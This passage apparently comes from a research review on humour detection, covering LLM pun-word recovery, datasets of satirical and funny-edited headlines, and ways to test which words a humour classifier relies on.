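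In *PunGraph*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models the pun word from written puns and asked for the alternative word or the two senses. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B got the alternative word wrong, its answer often sounded little like the pun word. Small models did better when given a list of similar-sounding words and dictionary senses. However, the system as described uses the list only for answers already known to be wrong. A user without the correct answers could not do this, so the reported gains are probably too optimistic. The lists could also supply replacements that keep only one sense of a pun word, such as "dawned on" or "bruised" for "hit".

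The comparison in *PunGraph* includes GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 but none of the leading models of late 2026, so its results are weak evidence about whether the best current models would still accept a ruined pun.

### Headlines that people made serious or funny

To test whether a score identifies the word a joke depends on, we need an independent way to identify that word. Yang, Lavie and colleagues (2015) tried to extract such words automatically in *Humor Recognition and Humor Anchor Extraction*. Human edits provide more direct evidence because they show which change removes or creates the humour.

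In *Reverse-Engineering Satire*, West and Horvitz (2019) collected edits through an online game. Players received a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and changed as few words as possible to make it look like real news. Other players then rated how serious the result seemed. One player turned "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" into a plausible headline by replacing "God" with "Bob Dylan".

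The game produced 2,801 edited versions of 1,191 headlines, and a third of the edits changed a single word. Of the 1,806 versions with at least two ratings, 654 convinced most of their raters. Among the successful edits that changed only one phrase, 89% changed a noun phrase, although only 59% of the phrases in the original headlines are noun phrases. Edits also changed the last phrase especially often, which is where the punchline of a longer joke usually comes.

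Players usually replaced words instead of deleting them, and 77% of successful single-word edits were replacements. This is a reason to be cautious about scores based on deletion. Deleting "God" leaves "diagnosed with bipolar disorder", which is neither satire nor a normal headline, whereas replacing it with "Bob Dylan" removes the joke and keeps the sentence intact.

Sometimes a joke depends on other words besides the one a player changed. In "New delicious species discovered", one player replaced "species" with "fruit". For almost the same headline, *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) gives an edit that removes "delicious". Either change spoils the joke, so a classifier that gave "delicious" a higher score than "species" would not be wrong.

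Some humorous headlines need two changes to become serious. "Fort Knox receives $85 from Cash4Gold" became serious when the sum changed to $85 million and the sender to the Federal Reserve. Changing only one would still leave an absurd headline. Because either word is enough to keep the headline funny, each could score low even if the classifier had recognised the joke.

Hossain, Krumm and Gamon (2019), in *President Vows to Cut Taxes Hair*, took the opposite approach and had editors make real headlines funny by replacing one noun, verb or named entity with a single word. Five judges graded each of the 15,095 results from 0 to 3. Changing "Fire and Fury" to "Fire and marshmallows" in a headline about North Korea scored 2.6, while changing "soldiers" to "rabbits" in a report of deaths scored 0. Edits near the end of a headline were funnier on average, which agrees with West and Horvitz's finding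 about the last phrase.

The word that made the difference is known for each of these headlines, but the grades are noisy. The judges' agreement was only 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.66 when Hossain and colleagues kept only the funniest and least funny tenths of the headlines, so a test of word scores should start with those. The judges could also see the original word and were told to count a headline as funny even if it was funny only in comparison with that word. When "BBC cuts ties" became "BBC cuts pies", part of the joke depended on "ties", which is missing from the input if a classifier is given only the edited headline.

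Researchers could use either collection to test word scores in two ways. They could check how often the word that people changed gets the highest score. They could also use the human edit as the removal method and compare the classifier's confidence on the funny and serious headlines. This avoids leaving a gap in the text, although some of the difference in confidence may come from what the new word adds.

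*Laughing Heads* (2021) reports that classifiers trained on West and Horvitz's headlines could pick the humorous headline from a matched pair about 78% of the time. One attention head learned to recognise the words that made a headline humorous, even though the training data did not mark them. Attention shows which words a component draws on, but it does not measure how far the classifier's confidence would fall without them, so these words could still get low causal importance scores. Removing or replacing each word in turn would show whether they do.

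Testing word scores in Hinglish would require pairs of funny and serious posts that differ by only a few words. *Getting Serious about Humor* used language models to edit funny texts into serious ones, including on a Hindi-English humour dataset, where bilingual annotators rated GPT-4's versions highly. A researcher could use these pairs to check whether the words that score high for humour are the ones that had to change to make the post serious.
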